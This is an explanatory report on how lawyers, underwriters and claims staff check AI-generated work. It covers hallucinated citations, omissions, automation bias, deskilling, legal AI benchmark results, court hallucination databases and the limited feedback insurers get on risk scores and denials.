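# Human expert checking of AI output in law and insurance, and the loss of the skills it depends on

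## What professionals are asked to check, and why their skill is in question

Lawyers, underwriters and claims staff make judgments that other people act on. A company leaves a contract because its lawyer said it could, and a family rebuilds its kitchen with the sum a claims handler approved. AI systems now do a growing share of the work behind these judgments, including finding court decisions, drafting documents, scoring insurance applications and estimating repair bills. A professional reviewer then accepts, corrects or rejects the output, and courts, regulators and clients rely on the reviewer to catch errors. Catching them takes skill, and even before today's AI systems there were reasons to think that people lose a skill, or never gain it, once a machine does the work for them.

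### Three pieces of work

A manufacturer wants to leave a supply contract two years early and asks its law firm whether it may. A young lawyer uploads the contract to an AI research tool, which within minutes returns a draft opinion containing a summary of the relevant clauses, several earlier court decisions and the conclusion that the client may leave. A partner reads the draft and signs it in the firm's name. If the draft omits a recent appeal ruling in which the court interpreted such clauses the other way, the manufacturer could terminate the contract, be sued by the supplier and have to pay for following its lawyer's advice. It may recover the money from the firm, but only by bringing a claim. In a court filing, a missed error also burdens the opponent and the judge, and courts have already punished lawyers for hallucinations, meaning content that an AI system made up and presented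 as fact, such as a nonexistent case.

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. According to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the association of US state insurance regulators, property and casualty insurers use AI for risk scoring, evaluating renewals and inspections. Say a baker applies for fire insurance. An AI system reads the application, the claims history and photographs of the building, and returns a risk score and a suggested premium, which an underwriter approves or changes. If the system mistakes the timber roof next door for the baker's and the underwriter misses the error, the baker pays too much or is refused cover. He sees only the price or the refusal, so he has little chance of finding the mistake. If the error is in his favour, the insurer charges too little and may not find out until there is a fire.

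Claims assessment means deciding whether a loss is covered and how much to pay. The NAIC page lists accident image analysis and estimates of the final settlement as current uses of AI. For example, a driver sends her insurer photographs of a dented car. An AI system lists the damaged parts, estimates the repair cost and drafts a settlement offer, and a claims handler authorises the payment. But the frame is bent behind the intact bumper. If the handler does not think of that, the driver receives too little money and may go on driving an unsafe car.

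A lawyer signs by name, while an underwriter or claims handler approves on behalf of a company, which answers to the customer and the regulator. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), a briefing for the NAIC, gives the American position that AI does not alter an insurer's legal obligations, whoever or whatever makes the decision. This matters because some applications and claims go through what insurers call straight-through processing, in which the system handles the case from start to finish with no human decision.

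The baker's wrong roof is an error of commission, meaning that the output contains something wrong. The missing appeal ruling and the unlisted frame damage are errors of omission, meaning that the output lacks something it needed. (Psychologists also use these terms for mistakes by a system's user, but here they describe only the output.) *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the AI rules of New York's courts, explains that a reviewer can check a quotation or a citation against the record, but can find an omission only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to do, because nothing in a draft points to what is missing.

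### Four ways for a check to fail

Verification is checking an AI output against sources, facts or independent reasoning before relying on it. Reading a draft to see whether it sounds right is not verification, however long it takes. The aim is what human-computer interaction researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, case by case. Williams reduces this to two measurable rates for a given tool and task: how often the reviewer accepts correct output, and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output (the detection rate). A reviewer who distrusts everything has a high detection rate but a low acceptance rate, and may make false overrides, which are changes that make a correct output wrong.

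Go back to the bent frame. A claims handler could miss it in at least four ways:

- She has seen several hundred good estimates in a row and no longer opens the photographs. This is automation complacency, reduced monitoring of a system because it is usually right.
- She opens the photographs, notices that the bonnet sits slightly crooked, and approves the estimate anyway because the system found nothing. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.
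- She looks carefully and sees nothing odd, although ten years ago, when she wrote the estimates herself, she would have. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use.
- She looks carefully and sees nothing odd because she joined the company after the system did and has never written an estimate. This is failure to form a skill, which happens when a system did the work through which people used to learn it.

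The complacent handler and the biased one may both be excellent at their job. They had the knowledge but did not apply it, so changing how the insurer arranges the work might be enough to help them. The deskilled handler needs practice, while the newcomer needs to be taught skills she may not suspect she lacks. In all four cases the visible result is the same, an estimate sent out with an error in it, so a count of missed errors cannot show by itself whether skill has declined. To find out, a researcher has to test people without the system, preferably more than once.

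### The argument in steps

The case for worrying about the supply of reviewers goes like this:

1. Checking AI output well takes expertise in the work itself. This is partly an empirical claim. Anyone with access to a database can establish that a cited case exists, while noticing the absence of a case takes somebody who knows the field. How much of real checking is of the second kind is a thing to measure.
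2. People gain this expertise by doing the work and keep it by continuing to do it. This is an empirical claim about learning and forgetting.
3. AI systems take over that work. This is an empirical claim too, and its truth varies by firm and by task.
4. So the supply of people who can check shrinks. This follows from steps 2 and 3 if nothing replaces the lost practice. How fast it shrinks is an empirical question.
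5. Meanwhile dependence on those people grows, because more of what they sign comes from a machine. This is empirical, and it turns on how often the machines are wrong.

A sceptic could argue that reviewing is itself practice. If a lawyer can find an omission only by redoing the work, then looking for missing rulings in every draft is still legal research, and step 2 gives no reason to expect her skill to fade. But checking this way saves her little time. A firm that adopted the tool for its speed will want her to check faster, which will give her less practice.

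Step 3 has a different weakness, which is that the tools may take over chores that never taught anyone much. Sorting invoices, for example, does not teach someone to be an underwriter. Writing the first draft of a legal opinion is harder to classify, because it is tedious for an experienced lawyer but may help train a new one.

If AI systems became so accurate that a shortage of reviewers stopped mattering, step 5 would no longer hold. That might happen for some tasks, but someone has to establish that a system is that accurate, and for legal work nobody is close to having the evidence. Williams notes that existing studies count how often particular tools fail at one point in time, without grading how serious the failures are or how easily a reviewer would notice them. Producing better evidence would require people who can tell a good opinion from a bad one.

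### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument is more than forty years old. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators are left to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

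An operator who takes over from the machine needs skills that automation has left unused. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like a novice. People also recall knowledge better when they use it often, and Bainbridge held that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked; people do not retain classroom teaching without practice. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, which is when he needs to be better than average. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.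 Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has raised a similar worry about young lawyers.

Monitoring is nearly hopeless in her account, though it sounds easier. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company also installed the machine because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asked the operator to confirm that its decisions are correct. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear how far his verdict can be trusted.

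Only some of this applies to a law firm or a claims department. A partner can put a draft opinion aside, look up the cases and return to it later, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet dial is also a poor guide to reading a contract. Bainbridge's points about knowledge apply best, since a lawyer's or an underwriter's skill is nearly all knowledge and judgement. The modern reviewer is worse off in one respect. Bainbridge wanted alarms for rare events and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but no alarm sounds when a precedent is missing, and a paragraph that misstates the law can read as smoothly as one that gets it right.

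Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies of operators and did not measure a loss of skill herself. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable and that the ironies remained. Because it relied on published cases, it could not establish how widespread they are. Her paper explains how lawyers and insurers could lose skill, but the prediction that they will needs evidence from their own fields.

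### How far the work has moved

Step 3 is the easiest to look up, although most of the numbers for lawyers come from companies that sell them software. LexisNexis' *Lawyer preference for AI grounded in legal sources rises to 81%* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 94% of 543 legal professionals using AI for legal work in a survey published in London in September. In the same survey, 74% used it at least weekly and 10% called themselves dependent on it. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on responses from more than 700 lawyers. Both companies sell legal research tools. Relativity, whose products handle legal data, commissioned the research firm IDC and reported a figure of 80.5% in *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026). These figures may overstate use, because vendors benefit when lawyers believe their peers have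 already bought AI tools, and people who answer a survey about AI may be keener on it than those who don't.

The figure is lower when surveys ask a stricter question. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) reports that just over half of that class regularly use AI at work, based on an annual survey of law school alumni that asked about AI for the first time this year. Williams cites a survey across professional services that put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026. He also cites a measure that does not rely on self-reports. In a sample of 1,600 US federal civil complaints, text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and people without lawyers also file complaints, but the upward trend is hard to dispute.

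"Using AI" covers many kinds of task. North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026), which compares several vendors' surveys, describes lawyers and staff who use it to write a first draft, summarise a file or condense a long email chain. Only the first of these clearly takes over work in the sense of step 3. The surveys also don't settle whether AI erodes skill. Bloomberg Law concluded that it is not doing so, while Everlaw's *In-House Legal Teams Are Using AI to Cut Law Firm Spend* (2026), from another software vendor, found that 63% of 300 in-house legal staff worried that over-reliance could. These are opinions from questionnaires, and people may not notice their own skill slipping.

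In insurance, more of the figures come from supervisors. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, but the survey began in May 2025, so practice has probably moved on. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as underwriting assistants and data extraction from medical reports. Taiwan's financial regulator has newer figures, which cover all kinds of AI. According to 聯合新聞網's *金管會公布最新AI使用調查結果 生成式AI使用比率大增至76%* (2026), a Taiwanese press report, 53% of the insurance sector uses AI, up from 43% in 2024, and 65% of life insurers do.

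Commercial figures for insurers vary more widely. AM Best's *Artificial Intelligence Appears to be Ready, But Most Insurers Are Not* (2026) is based on a November 2025 survey of 152 insurers and managing general agents, firms that underwrite on an insurer's behalf. The Royal Gazette reported that 41% said they actively use AI across core business areas, and nearly 20% considered themselves at an advanced stage. AM Best rates these companies, which gives them some reason to appear modern. Verisk, which sells underwriting data, reports in *Carriers adapt strategically as AI transforms insurance underwriting* that 70% of respondents have AI in full production for underwriting. Compared with the proofs of concept EIOPA reported, this figure suggests that Verisk's respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI.

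The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked more directly about the reviewer's role, though they surveyed the whole financial sector. In their survey, published in October 2026, 86% of 196 firms reported using AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the results describe only the participating firms and should be compared cautiously with the 2024 figure of 75%. Four in five of the firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, most of these agents recommend an action and leave the decision to a person, and only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. So for now, these firms are mostly adding work for reviewers rather than replacing them.

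## How lawyers check AI-written legal work, and what gets through

Before signing the draft opinion on the manufacturer's supply contract, the partner has to check whether the decisions it cites exist, whether the quotations are exact, whether the decisions support the points made, and whether they are still good law in the court that would hear the dispute. The partner also has to judge what the draft leaves out and whether its argument fits this client, which is harder. The partner can answer the earlier questions almost completely with a database, but it is very little help with the later ones.

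### From the citation to the law in force

A legal citation gives the volume and page where a decision appears, or the court's own number for the case, so looking it up requires care but no legal training. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service from Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that checks citations against a collection of more than 18 million. No collection is complete, so a citation missing from one is worth looking up in another before anyone calls it invented.

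Research services can also introduce errors. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about invented material. One entry from January 2026 concerns a declaration in a suit against Google that cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case. The court attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law and refused to impose sanctions.

The partner checks a quotation by opening the decision and searching for the words. This also takes little skill, apart from noticing whose words they are, because a judgment often sets out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it. This check is separate from looking up the case. In another January entry, *Fahey v. Wally's Las Vegas*, Charlotin counted five false quotations and no invented cases, so a reviewer who only confirmed that the cases existed would have found nothing wrong.

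Checking whether a decision supports a point takes someone who can read judgments. The reader has to separate what the court decided from what it merely mentioned, and see which facts the result depended on. A database can do little more than display the decision. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports interviews with American public defenders, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer. One of them complained that the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big legal research services, often cite cases for principles the cases do not contain. If asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, this lawyer said, a tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case that does not support that answer.

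An AI research tool can find a real statute on roughly the right subject and still misread the power it grants. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that read a Michigan statute as permission to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefit. The statute actually lets the state share information with the federal department responsible for food stamps.

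Lawyers also check whether the law is current, because a later court may have overruled the decision or the legislature may have changed the rule. They use a citator, a database that lists every later decision citing a case and flags those that overturned or weakened it. A citator answers much of that question, but the partner still has to know which courts bind the one that would hear the dispute. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is never enough, because an authority supports a claim only for a given jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings. Williams cites a New York judge who sees "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring the appellate decisions that control the case, as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

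Someone can also quote a statute word for word from the official code and still get today's law wrong. Vermont's code still prints a test for extended unemployment benefits that covers only benefit years beginning between January 1988 and March 1993, and the next subsection replaces it. Afane and colleagues use the passage to show why dates need attention.

### Looking for what is not there

A draft can omit a recent appeal ruling even if every decision it cites is real, accurately described and still binding on the court. Nothing in the draft would point to the missing ruling, so a partner checking the draft would have to repeat the research to find it.

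To find a ruling the draft missed, the partner has to start from the client's question, search for decisions on early termination, read the promising ones and follow the later cases that cite them. The citator will list the appeal court's ruling if it discussed any case in the draft, but not if it relied on a different line of cases. The database makes the search faster, but the partner needs to know the field to judge when to stop. A specialist who read the ruling the week it came out may spot the gap in seconds, while somebody new to contract law could search all afternoon using the wrong terms.

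In large lawsuits, lawyers already use software to sort a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant. They can estimate how many relevant documents the software missed by checking a sample of the ones it rejected. Williams points out that a generated document has no such set to sample. Nobody knows how many authorities a complete opinion would contain, so lawyers can't calculate what share of them the draft found.

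Redoing the work doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, even for experts with plenty of time. Each year lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling the unemployment insurance laws of every state. Afane and colleagues ran STARA, a Stanford research system, over the same laws. In 181 cases, STARA reported a provision where the lawyers had recorded none. The researchers checked the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of those cases. For Michigan, the lawyers had missed provisions on nine of 31 questions. Keyword searches miss provisions when states word the same idea differently or put rules in definitions and cross-references.

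This finding counts against using the human reviewer as the standard for judging the machine. It also shows that omissions come to light when somebody searches separately and compares the results. The researchers could read each provision STARA found to check it, but they did not systematically search again where both STARA and the government's lawyers had reported nothing. They acknowledge that everyone may have missed some provisions.

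The partner still has to check whether the argument fits the facts, which requires looking outside legal databases. The manufacturer may have sent its notice to the wrong address, or told the supplier last month that it was happy to continue. Those facts are in emails and in the client's memory. Hicks says only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch weak arguments, and cites tests that Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client had no need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Checking a brief's citations doesn't catch these mistakes, which can lose the client the case.

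### How often the tools are wrong

The figures people still quote most come from tests of 2024 tools. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put legal questions to three commercial research products that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning they retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, sums up the result as hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. The third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

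The errors in that study were not limited to invented cases. One answer relied on a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* describes another that presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. LLRX also notes that both companies have since released new products, CoCounsel and Protégé, which the study did not cover. The 17% to 33% range is therefore out of date as a measure of what lawyers buy today.

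Afane and colleagues published a newer independent test of commercial tools in March 2026. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law to test the survey tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis, which the companies advertise as comparing all fifty states within minutes. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%. Random guessing would get about half right. STARA, which the same research group had built for such work, scored 83%, or 92% after the researchers corrected the answer key for what the government's lawyers had missed.

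The two commercial tools made opposite kinds of error. Westlaw's produced 596 false claims that a provision existed. Lexis+ AI produced only 97 but found just 29% of the provisions in the answer key. A lawyer can catch false claims by opening each statute and crossing off the wrong ones, though the work is tedious. But the list from Lexis+ AI is short and mostly accurate, so a lawyer reading it has no sign that most of the provisions are missing. Lexis+ AI had the better accuracy score, yet it may well be the more dangerous tool for a reviewer.

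Lexis+ AI also gave inconsistent answers. When the researchers asked 24 questions first about all states at once and then about three states at a time, half the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The way a junior phrases a query can therefore affect which errors the partner has to catch.

Westlaw's 58% is not evidence of improvement over the older 42%, because the questions were of different kinds and the newer ones covered a single field of law. The researchers also did not fully correct the commercial scores for gaps in the government's list, although in a sample only five of Westlaw's 47 apparent false claims turned out to be right. The test does show that answers still need checking when a tool retrieves real statutes, and that omitted items can outnumber made-up ones.

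Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, split the answers of eight systems built by researchers into single claims and compared each claim with a reference. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference contradicted or did not support. For one of the best systems, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, this was true of only 1.5% of claims about European data protection law. But its answers contained about 18 claims on average, so one answer in five was affected, usually by one or two bad claims. A reader who checks only a few sentences of such an answer could easily miss them.

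In the same study, the tools did badly on questions that contained a mistaken assumption, at least in a set written by hand. A junior might ask what notice clause 14 requires for termination when clause 14 is about delivery. If the tool answers as if the assumption were correct, a partner who reads only the answer receives both the junior's error and the tool's.

Demir tested a related weakness. American judges often follow a citation with a short statement of what the cited case decided. Demir took 5,314 such passages and offered models several possible statements for each. In 1,670 of them, the correct statement was replaced with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models still chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings that couldn't search, so the percentages are weak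 evidence of how a good research product would perform. The tendency still matters because a lawyer is most tempted by a plausible citation when no real authority supports the point.

None of these tests covers a commercial legal product running on the strongest models of autumn 2026. Such products may well be better, but a firm would currently have to find out for itself by how much, and on which steps of the check.

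### What a count of court cases can tell

Court cases also provide evidence of the errors that got through. Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Demir found 2,203 in it on 19 October, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 2,334 on 23 November. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but according to Hicks, more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

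The database normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin makes a judgement call to include some decisions that involve only allegations. Other collectors use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British barrister's list, reached 100 cases in October, counting both suspected and confirmed ones.

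An error is therefore counted only if the person who drafted the document misses it, the document reaches a court, an opponent or a judge notices the error, the judge writes about it, and the decision reaches Charlotin. One January entry shows how easily a case can be missed. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court warned a litigant without establishing whether the brief contained hallucinations, and Charlotin's own checking software then found at least two. The manufacturer's opinion would never appear, because firms do not file their advice with a court.

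The database's 2,334 cases also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors or how often reviewers catch them, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many of those somebody checked. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". That seems fair for invented citations in filings, given how much courts receive, but it doesn't apply to wrong advice that never reaches a court.

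The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the counts for the latest quarters may grow as older decisions come to light. The total for 2026 is still far above that for 2025. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025.

Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and, according to Demir's summary, found no consistent fall in invented citations. GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Lawyers may have become more careful or moved to tools that look cases up. Errors may also have shifted towards kinds that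 courts notice less often.

The breakdown by type gives some support to that last idea. Demir counts 933 matters in the database, about 42%, in which somebody cited a real authority for something it does not support. Legal Reader reports a different tally by LawDistrict, which classed 53% of 3,609 individual errors as invented citations, 26% as misrepresented cases and 20% as false quotations. Misreadings are probably more common in filings than either count suggests, because it is harder for an opponent to show that a real case has been misread than to prove that a case does not exist.

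### Whose filings, and which check failed

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to find out which lawyers get caught. She read the orders in 114 American cases up to October 2025, excluding litigants without a lawyer. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than a thousand lawyers. Of the 34 cases where the AI tool was identified, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT, but six involved Westlaw's tools and three involved those of LexisNexis.

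Pfefferkorn links the pattern to heavy caseloads and little support, and that may be right, since a lawyer working alone has no colleague to read the brief. But she also describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so much of the 90% may simply reflect where lawyers work. To say that small firms check worse, one would need to know how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes, and those counts are missing. Larger firms have since made such errors too, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes hallucinations in prominent firms' court filings as recently as April 2026.

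The best-known failure is still *Mata v. Avianca*, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls the first high-profile instance of a lawyer using hallucinated authority in a brief. In a passenger's injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Looking up the decisions would have exposed them all, although the lawyers said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the court and the other side asked about the decisions, the lawyers used ChatGPT again to check them and filed the text it produced as copies. According to Charlotin's entry, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, more for standing by the mistake than for making it.

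In *Cork v Smith*, a case involving the law firm Pinsent Masons, the made-up authority was an insolvency rule. A reviewer could have confirmed every judicial decision in such a document and still missed it, because reviewers who routinely look up cases may not do the same for rules and statutes. Yet the simplest check would have caught it, since anyone who opened the rules would have seen that the provision was not there. Magesh and colleagues found a similar imaginary bankruptcy paragraph in 2024. An invented rule can look more harmless than an invented case because it has no parties or judge for a knowledgeable reader to find unfamiliar.

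Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known law firms, had to apologise in 2026 for AI errors in a court filing. A firm of that kind can afford good research tools and has plenty of people able to read a brief, so its apology is a reason to doubt that money and colleagues are enough to prevent such errors. Several people can each handle a document, assuming that somebody else has opened the sources.

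*Lnu v. Blanche*, a 2026 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, drew attention to the drafter's supervising lawyers, who had not verified the citations. Supervisors need their experience for harder checks, such as noticing that a relevant ruling is missing or that an argument does not suit the client, but not for looking up a citation. Their failure is therefore evidence about how lawyers divide the work of checking, and it does not show whether those supervisors would have caught an error that took skill to see.

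## How underwriters and claims staff check AI assessments, and what gets through

A law firm partner can check a doubtful citation by opening the decision, but an underwriter cannot check a doubtful risk score the same way, because no register lists the correct score for a building. She can still check some parts of the file against documents, and a fictional application and claim show which parts. Insurers arrange the steps differently, but any insurer will recognize most of them.

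### The baker's application

The baker's broker sends the insurer an application form for fire insurance, five years of claims history, photographs and a surveyor's report. An AI system first extracts data from these documents, such as the roof material, the sum insured and whether there are sprinklers. It records "sprinklers: yes", although the surveyor wrote that sprinklers cover the storeroom and that the bakehouse has none.

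The underwriter sees that entry on her screen, perhaps with a link to the page it came from. Checking it is like checking a quotation in a legal draft. She opens the survey, reads one sentence and corrects the entry, which takes a minute and requires little experience. Omissions are harder for her to catch. Suppose the surveyor also noted that the baker charges six electric delivery bikes overnight beside the flour store. If the insurer's form has no field for this, the remark won't appear on her screen, and she will find it only by reading the whole report.

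The system then calculates a score, say 32 out of 100, and suggests a premium, say $9,000 a year. The underwriter sees both numbers and, in some systems, a short list of the factors behind them. The list helps her catch large errors. If "sprinklers" is near the top, for example, she might check the survey again. She can also compare the premium with what she charged other bakeries, but one that is a fifth too low would still look normal.

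The bikes are a harder problem because the system's training data may include hardly any bakeries that charged batteries on the premises. If so, the data contain little information about how often such bakeries burn, and the score would be unreliable even if the remark had been in the data. An underwriter can't tell this from the number 32. She can see that the score doesn't account for the danger of battery fires only if she already knows about it.

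Next, the insurer's rules determine whether a person looks at the application. A rule might send it to straight-through processing if the sum insured is below a limit, the score is under 40 and the baker has made no recent claims. Misreading the sprinklers lowers the score, and the low score then keeps the file from the underwriter who could have noticed the mistake. An underwriter is therefore more likely to see a file when an error makes the risk look unusual than when it makes the risk look ordinary. An underwriter who handles only referred cases may catch most of the errors in them and still not know how often the system is wrong about the rest.

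The baker's building is valuable enough for the file to be referred to an underwriter. The file lists the high sum insured as the reason for referral, which draws her attention to the valuation and away from the bikes. She can accept the suggested terms, raise the premium, make the baker move the chargers or decline the risk. If she raises the premium to $12,000, nobody can tell that day whether she has corrected the system or wrongly overridden it.

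Some months later a senior colleague audits a sample of files. He can find the sprinkler error by comparing the survey with the data, and he can see whether the underwriter stayed within her authority and gave her reasons. Neither of them can look up the right premium, so his opinion of it is only a second underwriter's judgement.

### A fire at the bakery

Fourteen months into the policy, the bakehouse catches fire. The baker sends photographs, a builder's quote and an account of what happened. The AI system finds his policy, lists the damage, estimates the loss at $40,000 and recommends payment.

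Deciding whether the policy covers the loss is the part of the claim closest to legal work, because the policy is a text. Suppose the underwriter added an endorsement, a page that changes the standard wording, to exclude fires caused by charging batteries overnight. If the AI system compared the claim only with the standard wording, the claims handler gets a summary that lists the loss as covered and omits the endorsement. She will find the exclusion if she routinely reads the whole policy. Applying it is harder, because she cannot tell from a photograph whether a charger or an oven started the fire, so she needs an investigator's report.

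The severity estimate has lines for plaster, ceiling and paint. By comparing each line with the photographs, the handler can catch a charge for damage that isn't there, but not the missing line for soot inside the ovens' control units. A handler who has dealt with kitchen fires asks about the ovens anyway. The omission may also make the estimate low enough to keep the claim under the limit at which the insurer's rules require a person to review it.

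Mistakes in assessing a claim sometimes come to light quickly. The builder opens the wall, finds burnt wiring and sends a higher bill, or the ovens fail and the baker calls the insurer. But if the baker accepts a cash settlement and the ovens fail a year later, he may never connect the failure to the claim. And if the handler missed the exclusion, the insurer has paid the baker money it did not owe, and he has no reason to mention it. In such cases an audit is the main chance of finding the mistake, but an audit meant to save money will concentrate on overpayments rather than on underpayments such as the missed oven damage.

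### Errors that nobody hears about

Nobody outside the insurer has the same reason to scrutinize a risk score that an opposing lawyer has to attack every citation in a brief. It also takes a long time for events to show that a score was wrong.

Suppose the system's score implies that a bakery like this one has a fire once in 200 years, and the true figure is once in 100. The bakery has a 99% chance of no fire in any given year, so a year without one is almost no evidence about the score. An insurer with 1,000 such policies would expect five fires a year and get about ten. If the score were right, ten or more fires would occur by chance in only about 3% of years, so an analyst would soon suspect the scores for the whole group. The underwriter who approved 50 of those policies would see a fire about every two years, so she would have to wait a long time to learn anything from the fires about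 her own judgement.

That is the favourable case, because the insurer at least took on the policies. The table shows what the insurer can learn from each kind of decision.

| The insurer's decision | The risk | What the insurer sees later |
|---|---|---|
| Insures the baker | Good | Premiums and few claims |
| Insures the baker | Bad | Often nothing for years, then losses |
| Refuses the baker | Good | Nothing |
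| Refuses the baker | Bad | Nothing |

An insurer can't tell from its own records whether refusing an applicant was a mistake. If it turns down a baker and another company insures him profitably for ten years, the first insurer never sees the results. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are recorded only for the cases that somebody accepted. The next version of the scoring system is trained on those accepted cases. Underwriters get the same one-sided feedback, since they may find out that they were wrong to override the system and accept a risk, but never that they were wrong to override it and refuse one. Managers who study the losses will therefore find reasons to tighten the rules but very few to loosen them.

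An insurer can learn more about the system's errors from its prices than from its refusals. If the insurer quotes a baker too much, the baker goes elsewhere, and a long run of lost quotes suggests that the system overprices bakeries. It could also mean that a competitor has become careless and is charging too little.

In claims, a refused customer can object, so wrong denials leave some evidence. That evidence can be slight, as in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide public health insurance mainly to older Americans. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report from the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission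 denials* (2026), a medical society's summary, gives the figures for June 2024. The 19 companies reviewed denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

For every 1,000 requests, the companies denied 120. People appealed about 22 of those denials, and the companies reversed about 21. Nobody appealed the other 98, so the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 98 were correct, to 99%, if none were. The 95% reversal rate does not narrow this range much. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some people with equally strong cases will have been too ill or too tired to do so. A reversal may also result from documents that the first reviewer never received, in which case it isn't evidence of poor checking.

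The companies' denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences between their patients are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The figures show how little an insurer learns from its own denials. They cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, so they don't measure how well anyone checks an AI system.

### How far two underwriters differ

If events rarely show who was right, an insurer can ask another expert instead. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that tried this. The company had its underwriters independently set premiums for the same realistic files, and its claims adjusters independently value the same claims. Neither group had AI advice, so the exercise shows how much human judgement varied without it.

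The researchers compared each pair of people who had judged the same file by dividing the difference between their two figures by the average of the two. If one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700, the difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, which gives 55%. That was the median for underwriters, and the median for claims adjusters was 43%. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

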